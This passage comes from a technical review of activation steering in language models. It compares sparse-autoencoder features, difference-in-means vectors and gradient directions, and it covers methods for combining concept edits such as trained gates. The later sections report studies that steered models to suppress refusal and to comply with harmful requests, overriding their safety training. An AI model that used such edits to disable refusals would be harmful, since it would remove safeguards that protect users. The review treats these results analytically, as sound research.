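If the feature (0.6, 0.8) has activity 5 in the state (3, 4) and α is 8, the edit adds (8 − 5) × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (4.8, 6.4). Unlike plain addition, this edit moves a state less when the feature is already active.

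AxBench used existing SAEs from GemmaScope, a public collection for the Gemma models. It took its 500 concepts from the labels for these SAEs' features on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features. Each concept therefore had a feature that was supposed to match it, which should have favoured SAEs. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the labels, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. For the smaller Gemma model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version they were testing.

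### A good detector can be a poor edit

Bad labels don't fully explain the poor steering. Wu and colleagues ignored the features' labels and picked, for each concept, the feature that best separated the labelled training texts. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score barely changed, going from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear classifier is a more extreme case, with one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

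*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a result from brain imaging that a good detector may also reflect things other than the signal it detects. For example, suppose that a concept moves hidden states along (1, 0), and something unrelated, such as the formality of the text, moves them along (1, 1). With the concept at strength 2 and formality at 3, the hidden state is (2, 0) + (3, 3) = (5, 3). The best detector is the vector (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first. This cancels formality and gives exactly 2. Adding the same vector to the hidden state gives (6, 2), which corresponds to a concept strength of 4 and a formality of 2. The edit has strengthened the concept but also made the text less formal.

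If formality is unrelated to the concept in the training texts, it averages out of the difference in means, which then points along (1, 0). That would fit the AxBench results, where the difference in means steers better than the linear classifier, although the two detect concepts about equally well.

It doesn't explain why SAE features steer badly, since an SAE already has one vector for detecting and another for adding. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the features themselves have different jobs. Some mainly track what is in the input, and others mainly influence what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes, by comparing it with the stored vectors that the model uses to choose its output. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the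 feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that then ranks highest among the possible next tokens. With r for its rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the score nearly equals the increase in the token's probability.

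One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Strengthening it moderately did nothing useful, and strengthening it further made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores were common in the first half of the models' layers and high output scores in the last third, and few features had both. A label based on the texts that activate a feature is therefore least informative about the features that steer best.

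### Choosing features by what they cause

The output score can be used to select features before steering with them. Arad and colleagues applied it to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, using AxBench's pairs of concepts and features. After they dropped every feature with an output score below 0.1, the average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs at those layers. The new score at layer 31 was also higher than ReFT-r1's 0.401.

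The comparison makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, each concept in this test comes with one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts, including the difficult ones. Second, when Arad and colleagues ran the test without dropping anything, they got 0.293 and 0.387, already well above AxBench's figures. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible. Rerunning the test accounts for three quarters of the apparent improvement at layer 31, and the selection accounts for the rest. At layer 20, the selection contributed more than the rerun. The result supports the claim that the output score predicts which features will steer, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE can steer an arbitrary concept.

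Jørgensen and Hansen worked on the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, where users add tags like "baseball" to their posts. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, correcting for how common the tag was. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 uses and features with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best matches per forum.

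With these human labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored about 0.6 on the same model, but not as well as prompting. The LoRA score is for AxBench's concepts, however, not for these labels. Prompting also did better on the human labels than on AxBench's, which suggests that the human labels described easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen counter that, on the concept rating alone, features nearly caught up with prompting on the human labels but remained far behind on AxBench's. If easier concepts were the whole explanation, the gap between the two methods should not have narrowed so much.

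The choice of labels seems to have mattered more than the filter by output score, since removing the filter lowered the results only modestly. A purely correlational match to human tags was therefore enough to find features with the right effect, which is slightly puzzling because AxBench's selection by labelled examples was not. Jørgensen and Hansen also call the result surprising. A plausible reason is that they searched many features and tags for the strongest matches anywhere, whereas AxBench required a match for each concept on a fixed list. Their search produces a catalogue of what an SAE happens to represent well, but someone who has written a definition of "concise" and wants an edit for it needs a match for that particular concept.

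Labels look even less reliable in a study that checked outputs with programmed rules instead of a judge. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma towards formats such as JSON, a standard notation for data. The difference in means produced valid JSON for 97.56% of the test questions, while three SAE features whose labels all referred to JSON produced it for 43.9%, 25.61% and 0%. For writing entirely in lower case, the difference in means reached 95.56%. Two SAE features reached 91.11% and 92.22%, although their labels concerned subjects such as audio and punctuation and had no connection with lower case.

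Although prompting usually worked best in Xie's results, directly telling the model to write in lower case worked only 80% of the time, less often than any of the three edits. On mathematics problems, Xie reports that SAE features did better than the difference in means, with a steering strength that faded as the response went on. The experiments used a single run, and some tasks had fewer than 30 training examples.

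### Labels that are true only while the feature is left alone

A label can also describe a feature correctly in normal use but stop applying when someone changes the feature's activity. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that one steering run at one strength can't reveal this, so they varied the strength.

One of their features, in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, was most active when the model said it had no personal thoughts or feelings. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". Without any edit, 87.5% of responses to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. If the label described what the feature causes, strengthening the feature should have kept that share high. Instead, the share fell to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, and the model wrote about being deep in contemplation and introspection.

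At a strength of 500, however, only 12 of 96 responses were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without the edit. The usual automatic check, which detects very short responses and words repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the edited responses. The effect in Qwen might therefore be partly a result of the edit damaging the model's output.

A similar feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, labeled "AI self-disclaimer", gives cleaner evidence. Weakening it reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of responses, as the label would suggest. But it also raised the share of responses written as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gives no reason to expect, and the text stayed nearly as varied as normal. This is only one feature, tested with 36 responses per strength, and a planned screen of 50 features in Qwen found no other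 clear case. How often such side effects occur in coherent text is unknown, partly because strengths large enough to change the style usually also ruin the text.

Even occasional cases where a feature's effect changes with strength make it harder to treat features as parts with known functions. A label that is accurate at one strength may not be accurate at another, and combining edits often requires changing their strengths.

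### Directions computed from gradients

If the texts that activate a direction are a poor guide to its effects, one could use a gradient to compute the direction from the effects. The gradient measures how much a small change in each number of the hidden state would change the log probability of a chosen output. For a hidden state with two numbers, if increasing the first by 0.01 raises the log probability of "she" by 0.03 and changing the second has no effect, the gradient is (3, 0). Moving the hidden state slightly in that direction makes "she" more likely.

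*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary differences in means on 15 tasks and ten models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included grammatical gender and number, the language of a text, and facts about countries. Each example was a context with two possible next words, such as "she" and "he". One method averaged the differences between the hidden states after the two words, and another averaged the differences between the two words' gradients. The paper measured steering by the change in the target word's probability, without using a language model as a judge. It used steering strengths that left the model's general ability to predict text almost intact.

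The difference in means was best at detection. Averaged gradients of the hidden state steered about twice as well as the difference in means, and editing the weights with their own averaged gradients worked slightly better still. SAE features had the smallest effect, moving the target probability by about five percentage points on average.

Drechsel and Herbold point out one reason the two kinds of vector might differ. When the context is the same, the hidden states for "she" and "he" are identical until the word appears. A difference in means can only be measured after that point, but an edit has to act before it. The gradient is available at the earlier position because it measures how the hidden state there affects either word. This is only part of the explanation for SAEs, since selecting SAE features by their activity before the target word raised the average effect only from 5 to 7.5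 percentage points.

The experiment steered with each averaged vector at the layer where it best detected the concept. That may have put some vectors at a disadvantage, because the best layer for detection need not be the best for steering. Most of the advantage of hidden-state gradients disappeared when the edits covered all layers, so the choice of layer also affected the result. The test also covers only one word. A vector that reliably produces "she" as the next word could still fail to steer a whole paragraph, which is what AxBench measures.

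### How much weight the scores can bear

A language model assigns the AxBench ratings, and it makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that received a concept rating of zero even though they discussed the target topic or one very close to it. Because the ratings are combined with a harmonic mean, each such mistake reduces the overall score to 0, when it could have been as high as 2. They also ran a small trial with Danish university students, who tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the model did. The trial found no clear sign that the model favoured one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule that out. The rerun by Arad and colleagues is more worrying, because it nearly tripled the score for SAEs at one layer with the same concepts and features. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between scores from separate papers probably mean little. The gap between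 prompting and the difference in means is much harder to dismiss, because it averages 0.66 and was measured within one study.

The 500 concepts are a narrower sample than one might expect from so many. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Simple word counts also do well at detecting the concepts, which suggests the same bias towards particular words. It's fairly easy to tell whether a response mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, but harder to judge whether it is tactful, or concise without leaving out anything important. Good results on concepts tied to particular words may not carry over to these more abstract ones.

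AxBench also fixes the layers in advance, which can make a good vector look weak. To find out how much of the difficulty comes from searching for the right layer and strength, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* counted how many trials each concept needed to reach 95% of its best result. Restricting the search to the 15 layers where the differences between texts with and without the concept agreed most cut this number by 39.8% on average. For the concepts that remained hard, these differences pointed in a consistent direction within each question, but that direction changed from one question to the next. Concepts with more of this variation tended to have lower best scores (correlation −0.46). A better search would therefore probably raise the scores for simple vectors in AxBench, but for some concepts a single vector is a compromise between several directions, whichever layer is chosen.

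The AxBench figures are from 2025 and shouldn't be taken as the current best. Later methods such as RePS and HyperSteer train vectors on examples, or train a function that produces an edit suited to the context. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* describes these methods as giving strong control, but with more complicated training and edits that are harder to interpret. Both Gemma models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Larger models might have cleaner internal directions, which would help steering, but they are also likely to follow prompts better, as the larger Gemma did.

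Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting is a slightly unfair comparison, since developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, where a successful edit can confirm a feature's label. The unfairness hardly matters to someone who only wants a model to mention a bridge, because a sentence in the prompt works better. Prompting is also a demanding baseline for combining concepts, since a prompt such as "answer in concise Spanish" already combines them through ordinary grammar. Edits would have to offer something that prompts don't, such as finer control over strength or resistance to users who try to talk the model out of its instructions, but AxBench measures neither.

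## Adding several concept vectors at once

The simplest way to steer towards two concepts is to add both vectors during the same run:

h′ = h + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the vectors for "Spanish" and "concise", rescaled to length one, and α₁ and α₂ are their steering strengths. Adding them takes no training beyond what the individual vectors needed. There is a reasonable argument for why this should work and when it should fail.

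### Why two edits might simply add up

The argument extends the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering adds to a concept's log odds in proportion to its strength. They derive this from the linear representation hypothesis. A hidden state h is assumed to be a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how much of that concept is present, and the directions are nearly at right angles to each other. The log odds of a concept are then a linear function of the hidden state:

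log odds = w · h + b

where w points along the concept's own direction d. Adding m copies of d raises the log odds by m(w · d), whatever h was before. Adding a different concept's direction, at right angles to w, leaves them unchanged. So under these conditions each of two edits shifts its own concept by the usual amount.

For example, a probability of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. A shift of 2 raises them to −0.2, a probability of about 45%. If "Spanish" and "concise" are independent, both start at 10%, and both receive a shift of 2, the probability of getting both rises from 1% to about 20%. So even when concepts compose perfectly, a combination is less reliable than its parts. Ten independent edits that each work 90% of the time would all work in only 35% of responses.

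Bigelow and colleagues found that a vector's effect adds quite precisely to the effect of examples in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, their formula predicted how many examples were needed at each steering strength to make a persona more likely than not (correlation 0.97). They didn't add two concept vectors, and their concepts had only two values, whereas a concept such as the language of a response can have hundreds.

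### How overlap causes interference

If the two vectors are not at right angles, each edit also moves the hidden state along the other vector. For vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so the movement along u₁ is

(α₁u₁ + α₂u₂) · u₁ = α₁ + α₂ × cosine

The table uses a strength of 4 for both vectors. Its probabilities are based on the assumptions that each concept starts at 10% and that each unit of movement adds 0.5 to its log odds.

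| Cosine | Movement along each vector | Probability of each concept | Length of the combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 45% | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 69% | 6.9 |
| −0.5 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 23% | 4.0 |

Anyone who knows the cosine can correct for it by changing the strengths. Strengths of 2.7 at a cosine of 0.5, or 8 at a cosine of −0.5, bring the movement back to 4. With more vectors, the overlaps add up unless positive and negative cosines cancel. If ten vectors all have cosines of 0.1 with each other and each has a strength of 4, the movement along each is 4 + 9 × 0.4 = 7.6, nearly double the intended amount. With only two such vectors, it would be 4.4.

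The calculation assumes that the model reads a concept along the same direction that the edit uses, which isn't guaranteed. In the earlier example with formality, the concept lay along (1, 0), formality along (1, 1), and the best detector for the concept along (1, −1). The two edits have a cosine of 0.71, but adding (1, 1) doesn't change the detector's output. Adding (0, 1), which is at right angles to the concept's edit, lowers the output by 1. If later layers read the concept as this detector does, the angle between the two edits poorly predicts how much they interfere.

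The geometry also doesn't account for the later layers, which are nonlinear, so the combined effect of two edits need not be the sum of their separate effects. Even edits at right angles make the total change larger, and ten of them at strength 4 move the hidden state by 12.6. Bigelow and colleagues found that at high strengths the log-odds rule breaks down and the probability drifts towards 50%, which is chance for a Yes or No question, even after many examples in the prompt. Two edits that are each just within the usable range might therefore exceed it together.

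### Mixed results in 2024

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) combined difference-in-means vectors for five behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat: myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They measured how often the model's answers to two-option questions matched each behaviour.

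First they merged all five vectors into one, in eight ways, and added or subtracted it at a single layer. This was largely unsuccessful. Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction, and even there one of the subtractions raised myopia instead of lowering it. Adding the merged vector generally reduced opposition to immigration, and subtracting it generally had the opposite effect.

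Half of the merged vectors were averages, which cut each component to a fifth of its strength, so weak effects from those vectors are not evidence of interference. The reversals could occur because some vectors point in partly opposite directions. Suppose all five vectors have equal length and strength, and the other four each have a cosine of −0.3 with the immigration vector. Their sum then moves the hidden state along the immigration vector by 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2 times as much as that vector would alone, which is slightly backwards. The study doesn't report the angles, so this is a guess.

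Van der Weij and colleagues then added each vector at its own layer, from layer 11 to layer 15, with one common strength. Myopia and wealth seeking now responded about as well as they had to single vectors. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and unreliably. Sycophancy did not respond at all, but its vector had barely worked alone. At moderate strength, the model's general ability to predict text fell by only a couple of percentage points. The benefit of using separate layers is a little surprising, because the residual stream sums edits from neighbouring layers anyway. The researchers had expected the edits to interfere with one another in this setup too, since a vector added at one layer acts on hidden states that the edit at the previous layer has already changed.

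Choosing the strength is harder with several concepts, because different concepts need different strengths. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, edited the output of every attention head in every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They steered language and formality, among other properties. When they steered towards Italian only at the first token, the model began its answer about desert biomes with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at strength 1 gave a good Italian answer, while strength 4 gave Italian nonsense. For formal and informal style, even weak steering at every token made the text noticeably less fluent.

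Their remedy is to compute a new strength for each concept at every token. They run the model once without the edit and once with it at strength 2, and compare the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Its value, capped at 2, becomes the strength. If the unedited model gives "Two" 90% and "Due" 10%, and the edited one gives the reverse, the divergence is

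0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

so the edit is strong. Once the answer is under way in Italian, both runs predict much the same words and the strength falls towards zero. In most of the tests that combined two properties, this gave the best balance between control and fluency. A prompt with four examples mostly got the language right and ignored the informal style. The method does need extra runs of the model for every token, and the evidence comes from one model.

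In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) added each concept vector at a single layer, the one where it had worked best alone, because merging vectors had failed for van der Weij and colleagues. Their concepts were checkable instructions, and each vector was the mean difference in activations between prompts with and without the instruction. The conciseness vector gave unusually fine control over length. As its strength rose from 0 to 10, 20 and 40, Phi-3's outline for a film plot shrank from 324 words to 203, 81 and 23.

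In Phi-3, Stolfo and colleagues tried combining a format with a length limit, and lower case with the exclusion of a word. In both cases, the model followed both instructions more often than without steering. A vector built from "do not use this word" promoted the word, so they built a vector for including the word and subtracted it. Some steered responses contained nonsense or repetition. The combinations were a small part of the study, and they expected conflicting instructions to need more work.

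By the end of 2024, adding several concept vectors at once had failed at one layer, partly worked at neighbouring layers, and worked with a few pairs of concepts in single models. The studies used different concepts, models, strengths and editing locations, so it is impossible to say which difference affected the results.

### Language and conciseness in four models

Much of the later work gave up on plain addition and trained extra components, such as gates or steering tokens, to reduce the conflicts. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) returned to plain addition and asked whether poorly chosen layers and strengths had caused the earlier failures. They steered language, conciseness, and refusal in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They suppressed refusal to study a known weakness of safety training.

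The language vectors were differences in means between English sentences and sentences in each of nine other languages, with 260 sentences per language. For conciseness, they used 540 prompts with and without an added phrase such as "Be concise". They rescaled every vector to length one and tested it alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest of these layers and almost never at the latest. Conciseness generally did best at the second-earliest. They then fixed these settings for the combinations:

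| Model | Language layer | Language strength | Conciseness layer | Conciseness strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16 | 4 | 36 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 40 | 22 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 80 | 28 | 80 |

The Qwen strengths are larger because the difference vectors between hidden states are much longer in those models. Several of the chosen strengths are the highest that Kang and colleagues tried (8 for Llama and 80 for Qwen), and the chosen language layer is always the earliest they tried, so better settings may lie outside the range they searched.

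To score the combination of language and conciseness, they gave each model 70 ordinary English questions and took the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of responses that a classifier identifies as the target language with over 95% confidence, the reduction in length relative to a baseline response, and a language model's rating of relevance and coherence. They compared the results with those from a prompt that combined the best of three wordings for each attribute, such as "Answer in German" with a request to be brief.

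On this pair, steering generally scored below the prompt. Its scores also varied between languages more than the prompt's average suggests they had to. Steering was weakest in the smallest Llama model and strongest in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where most languages scored well. Steering language and refusal together worked better, beating the prompt on average in all four models.

One of the examples of success shows that an output can score well without fully answering the question. When asked how vaccinations protect individuals and communities and what herd immunity is, the smallest model answered in German with a text meaning "Vaccines protect against infections: No infection: No illness, no pain." The answer is concise, but it has grammatical errors and doesn't explain herd immunity.

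The way the score combines its parts is also a weakness. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response, but Kang and colleagues first average each measure over all responses. If half the responses are in Spanish at full length, the other half are in English but 90% shorter, and all are relevant, the measures are 0.5, 0.45 and 1. The score is then 0.57, although no response is both Spanish and concise. The length measure can also make the score too low, because it counts tokens and some languages need more tokens than English for the same content. A change of language can therefore make a response look less concise.

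When all three attributes were combined, steering scored higher than prompting in every model, though results varied more between languages than for either pair. This is probably the paper's least informative result about composition. The models often refused when prompted, which lowered the score steering had to beat, and outscoring a prompt that the model refuses to follow is no evidence that the three edits kept their separate effects. Kang and colleagues note these refusals and describe the experiment as exploratory. They also used one model's responses as the length baseline for all four.

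### Does orthogonality explain the successes?

Kang and colleagues found that their vectors for language, conciseness and refusal had cosines close to zero at all depths, though the cosine between language and conciseness was slightly positive in the late layers. Since this was also the less successful pair, they conjecture that vectors must be nearly orthogonal to combine well. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, adding refusal steering made results worse than language steering alone only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers.

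This is suggestive, but there are reasons to doubt it. Three attributes make only three pairs, and the pairs differ in more than their angles. Conciseness is measured differently from the other two attributes, and its measure has the token problem just described. The overlap between language and conciseness appears at late layers, while the edits were at early and middle ones. Kang and colleagues suspect that this overlap reflects the text's length in tokens more than any shared concept.

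A small positive overlap should also slightly strengthen both edits rather than weaken them. If the cosine were 0.1 at the layers that matter, the strengths used for the smallest Llama would move the hidden state by 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 along the language vector and 6 + 0.4 = 6.4 along the conciseness vector. The extra movement could still do harm by pushing the hidden state out of its usable range, but a change this small seems unlikely to explain a visibly worse result.

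Near-orthogonality is also expected by default. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Concept vectors are not random, and some overlap heavily. At early layers, Kang and colleagues found cosines of roughly 0.6 to 1 between the vectors for different languages, presumably because they all point away from English. Still, a cosine near zero is weak evidence that two concepts have separate mechanisms in the model, since most unrelated pairs would also have a cosine near zero.

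A better test would change only the angle between the vectors. One could remove the conciseness vector's component along the language vector, restore its original length, and see whether the pair works better together. Without such an experiment, the evidence supports using a large cosine as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a small cosine causes edits to combine. The failures with language and conciseness suggest that a small cosine is not enough.

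### What a separate search for each concept achieves

The study does better on predictability than its scores might suggest, because Kang and colleagues chose each layer and strength from single-concept runs and didn't adjust them for the pairs. The combinations were therefore held out. At 20 settings per concept, this approach requires 200 tests for ten concepts, while searching every combination of settings for each of the 45 pairs would require 400 × 45 = 18,000. However, the questions were not held out, since the researchers used the same 70 to choose the language and conciseness settings and to score that pair.

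Someone with a good Spanish edit and a good conciseness edit has a sensible starting point for combining them without a new search, but would still have to test the pair to find out whether it works. Predicting the result would mean taking the success rate of each edit on its own, assuming independence or correcting for the measured overlap, and calculating how often one response should satisfy both. Kang and colleagues compare combinations with prompts and with single edits, but make no such prediction. The wide variation between languages suggests that such predictions would often be wrong.

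## Training concept edits to work together

Kang and colleagues gave each concept a single strength for the whole response, regardless of whether the text was already in Spanish or a second edit was active. Training can make the strength depend on both the text so far and the other active edit. But if two edits work together only after being trained as a pair, each new combination would need its own training. A method's performance on untrained combinations therefore matters at least as much as its average score.

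### A strength computed from the hidden state

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, leave the concept vectors fixed and train only their strengths. At every layer, each concept has a difference in means d, rescaled to length one, and a gate that computes the strength from the current hidden state:

α = w · h + b

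h′ = h + αd

Training sets the vector w and the number b separately for each layer. The single-concept version, called CLAS, comes from earlier work by Hsu and colleagues.

In the two-dimensional Spanish example, d is (0.6, 0.8). If training gives w = (−0.3, −0.4) and b = 4, the average English answer, (2, −1), gets a strength of −0.6 + 0.4 + 4 = 3.8, while the average Spanish answer, (5, 3), gets only 1.3. The gate has the same form as a rank-one DiReFT edit, except that the direction of the change is a difference in means, not a trained vector.

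Each gate learns from 60 example responses that show the concept, in 32 training steps. A larger model wrote most of the examples for the behaviours, and the language examples are translations. The objective is to make those responses more probable, plus a penalty that keeps the gate from shutting off:

λ × average of (α − α*)²

Here α* is the constant strength that works best for the model. If α* is 3, the two strengths in the example contribute 0.64 and 2.89 to the penalty, while a gate stuck at zero would contribute 9 everywhere. In two Llama models, removing the penalty lowered the average score for single concepts by 4.7 and 3.3 points out of 100.

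Averaged over all single concepts and models, gates scored 84.1, prompting 80.3 and constant strengths 74.8. For informal style, however, gates scored 15.4, against 48.1 for constant strengths and 41.5 for prompting.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

The simplest way to combine gates is to train each one alone and add up the edits. Gurgurov and colleagues call these independent gates. Their weakness is that each gate is then applied to hidden states that the other edit has already changed, which never happened during its training. Suppose a humour edit at earlier layers moves the hidden state by 4 along the Spanish vector. The Spanish gate in the example would then cut its strength by 2, even though the text is no more Spanish than before.

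Sequential training keeps the first concept's gate fixed and trains the second with both edits active. Joint training (Joint-CLAS) starts from the two single-concept gates and trains them together on responses meant to show both concepts. It has no penalty for weak gates. Starting from random values instead lowered the scores by 11.1 and 9.3 points in the same two Llama models.

The main experiment covers nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, nine target languages and 14 behaviour directions. The directions are the opposite ends of seven behaviours, such as formal and informal. Combining each language with each direction gives 126 pairs. The score is a harmonic mean of success on each concept and, for most behaviours, relevance to the question. Like Kang and colleagues' score, it has the weakness of combining averages over many responses.

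| Method | Average score | What it fits to each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | 82.5 | both gates |
| Sequential gates | 78.3 | one gate |
| Prompting | 72.4 | nothing |
| Independent gates | 64.8 | nothing |
| Constant strength | 49.6 | nothing |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | one strength |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | one strength |

The two methods that train on the pair beat prompting, and all the other steering methods lose to it. Joint gates also scored at least 80 on every model when trained for each combination of a language, a style and a safety behaviour.

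The averages hide a lot of variation. These are the scores for humorous responses in five languages from Llama-3.1-8B, with 90 test questions behind each number:

| Method | German | Italian | Russian | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 87.2 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 48.1 | 28.9 |
| Constant strength | 20.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 55.5 |
| Independent gates | 88.5 | 73.0 | 82.3 | 74.0 | 97.5 |
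| Sequential gates | 88.6 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 52.3 | 94.1 |
| Joint gates | 87.7 | 86.1 | 60.3 | 67.9 | 88.6 |

Independently trained gates did as well as jointly trained ones for humorous German, but joint training made the results much worse for humorous Russian. One could not have predicted from the single gates, even good ones, which pairs needed more training.

The experiment probably understates how well constant strengths can work. It adds each vector at every layer with the same strength, whereas Kang and colleagues picked one suitable layer per concept. So the 33-point gap between joint gates and constant strengths also reflects how heavily the constant edits were applied.

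### Is prompting at a disadvantage?

Each prompt in this comparison was a single short sentence, such as "Respond in German, humorously," with no examples. The joint gates had 60 training responses for each pair, in addition to the examples that trained the single gates. A fairer test would have put some of those responses in the prompt, or at least tried several wordings and kept the best, as Kang and colleagues did.

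Two behaviours also lower prompting's average. In the single-concept tests, prompting scored 15.4 for toxic text and 8.4 for complying with harmful requests. Gates scored 61.0 and 90.5 after training on responses from a model without safety training. This shows that gates can override a model's refusals, but it has little to do with composition. Without those two behaviours, prompting averages 86.8 over the remaining single concepts and gates average 84.8.

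The overall averages alone aren't enough to make the same correction for the pairs, but the Llama results for humour, which involve no refusals, give some idea. Over all nine languages, joint gates averaged 80.2 and prompting 70.4. Much of that lead comes from English, where prompting scored only 28.9. Most test questions were in other languages, and this model often failed to switch to English when asked, a problem the other eight models mostly didn't have. Without English, the averages are 79.2 and 75.6. Joint gates probably beat a one-line prompt on the pairs they were trained for, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

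### What was new in the test on unseen languages

Gurgurov and colleagues report that joint gates generalise to languages outside their training data, but only the language of the question was new in this test. They asked questions in Chinese, Portuguese, Hindi, French, Czech, Greek and Norwegian, and steered the responses towards the same nine target languages as before, combined with six style directions. The gates had been trained on all 54 of these language and style pairs. A Hindi question might therefore call for a formal German answer, which the gates had already been trained to produce.

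Joint gates scored 68 on these questions, compared with 45 for constant strengths and 79 for prompting. The vectors and gates carry over to new input languages to some extent, but prompting handled the change better. The result is also consistent with the suspicion about safety behaviours, since the test left them out and prompting scored highest. We can't tell how many points the joint gates lost because of the new languages, since the average of 82.5 covers a different set of behaviours.

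The study doesn't test joint gates on a held-out combination. For example, one could train the German and humour gates together, and the Italian and formality gates together, then combine the German gate with the formality gate. The closest the study comes to such a test is its use of independent gates, which scored 17.7 points below joint gates.

Training a joint pair took only about four and a half minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about four minutes for a single gate. But ten concepts allow 1,013 combinations of two or more. If the larger combinations took no longer than a pair, training them all would take about 77 hours for one model, not counting any search for good settings. Each combination would also need suitable training responses and a check that it works.

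### The cost in general knowledge

To measure side effects, the researchers gave two Llama models four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates for two concepts and 41.6% with two constant edits. With the constant edits, the larger Llama's accuracy fell to 25.1% on MMLU, a broad test with four options per question. That is about what guessing would give.

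Joint training explains little of this difference. Independent gates for two concepts averaged about 62% over the same two models, so the benefit comes mostly from letting the strength vary. These results cover only four of the 126 pairs. A seven-point loss is also not negligible for someone who wanted to change only the language and tone.

### What joint training does to the parts

Independent and joint gates use the same concept vectors, so the gap between them must come from the strengths. Kang and colleagues conjecture that edits combine well when their vectors are nearly at right angles. Most pairs of vectors in this study also had small cosines, but independent gates still fell well short of joint gates.

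Joint training also changed how the gates behave. A gate can produce a negative strength, which pushes away from its concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths from two independently trained gates had the same sign at 71% of the layers and tokens. After joint training, the signs matched at only 39%, so in most cases one edit was adding its concept while the other was subtracting its own. Both gates were also much more active.

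This is a problem if the edits are meant to be reusable. A jointly trained humour gate that subtracts the humour vector at many layers is better described as half of an edit for "humorous German" than as an edit for "humorous". The German gate in that pair also differs from the one in "formal German", so the method produces 14 German edits, none of which represents German in general. Sequential training is better in this respect because it leaves one of the two gates unchanged.

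Gurgurov and colleagues argue that joint training reduces cancellation between the edits. They divide the length of the combined edit by the sum of the two strengths, and find that this ratio rises from 0.765 to 0.793. The ratio is hard to interpret, however, because it also rises when one edit is much stronger than the other. For two vectors at right angles, it is 0.71 (5/7) with strengths of 3 and 4, but 0.88 with strengths of 1 and 7.

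### Combining through a classifier or a rotation

K-Steering and ORBIT avoid training for each combination. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one small network to recognise several tones or debating styles from a hidden state. To steer towards "casual" and "concise", K-Steering computes the gradient of the network's average score for those two labels and moves the hidden state along it:

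h′ = h + α × gradient of the average score

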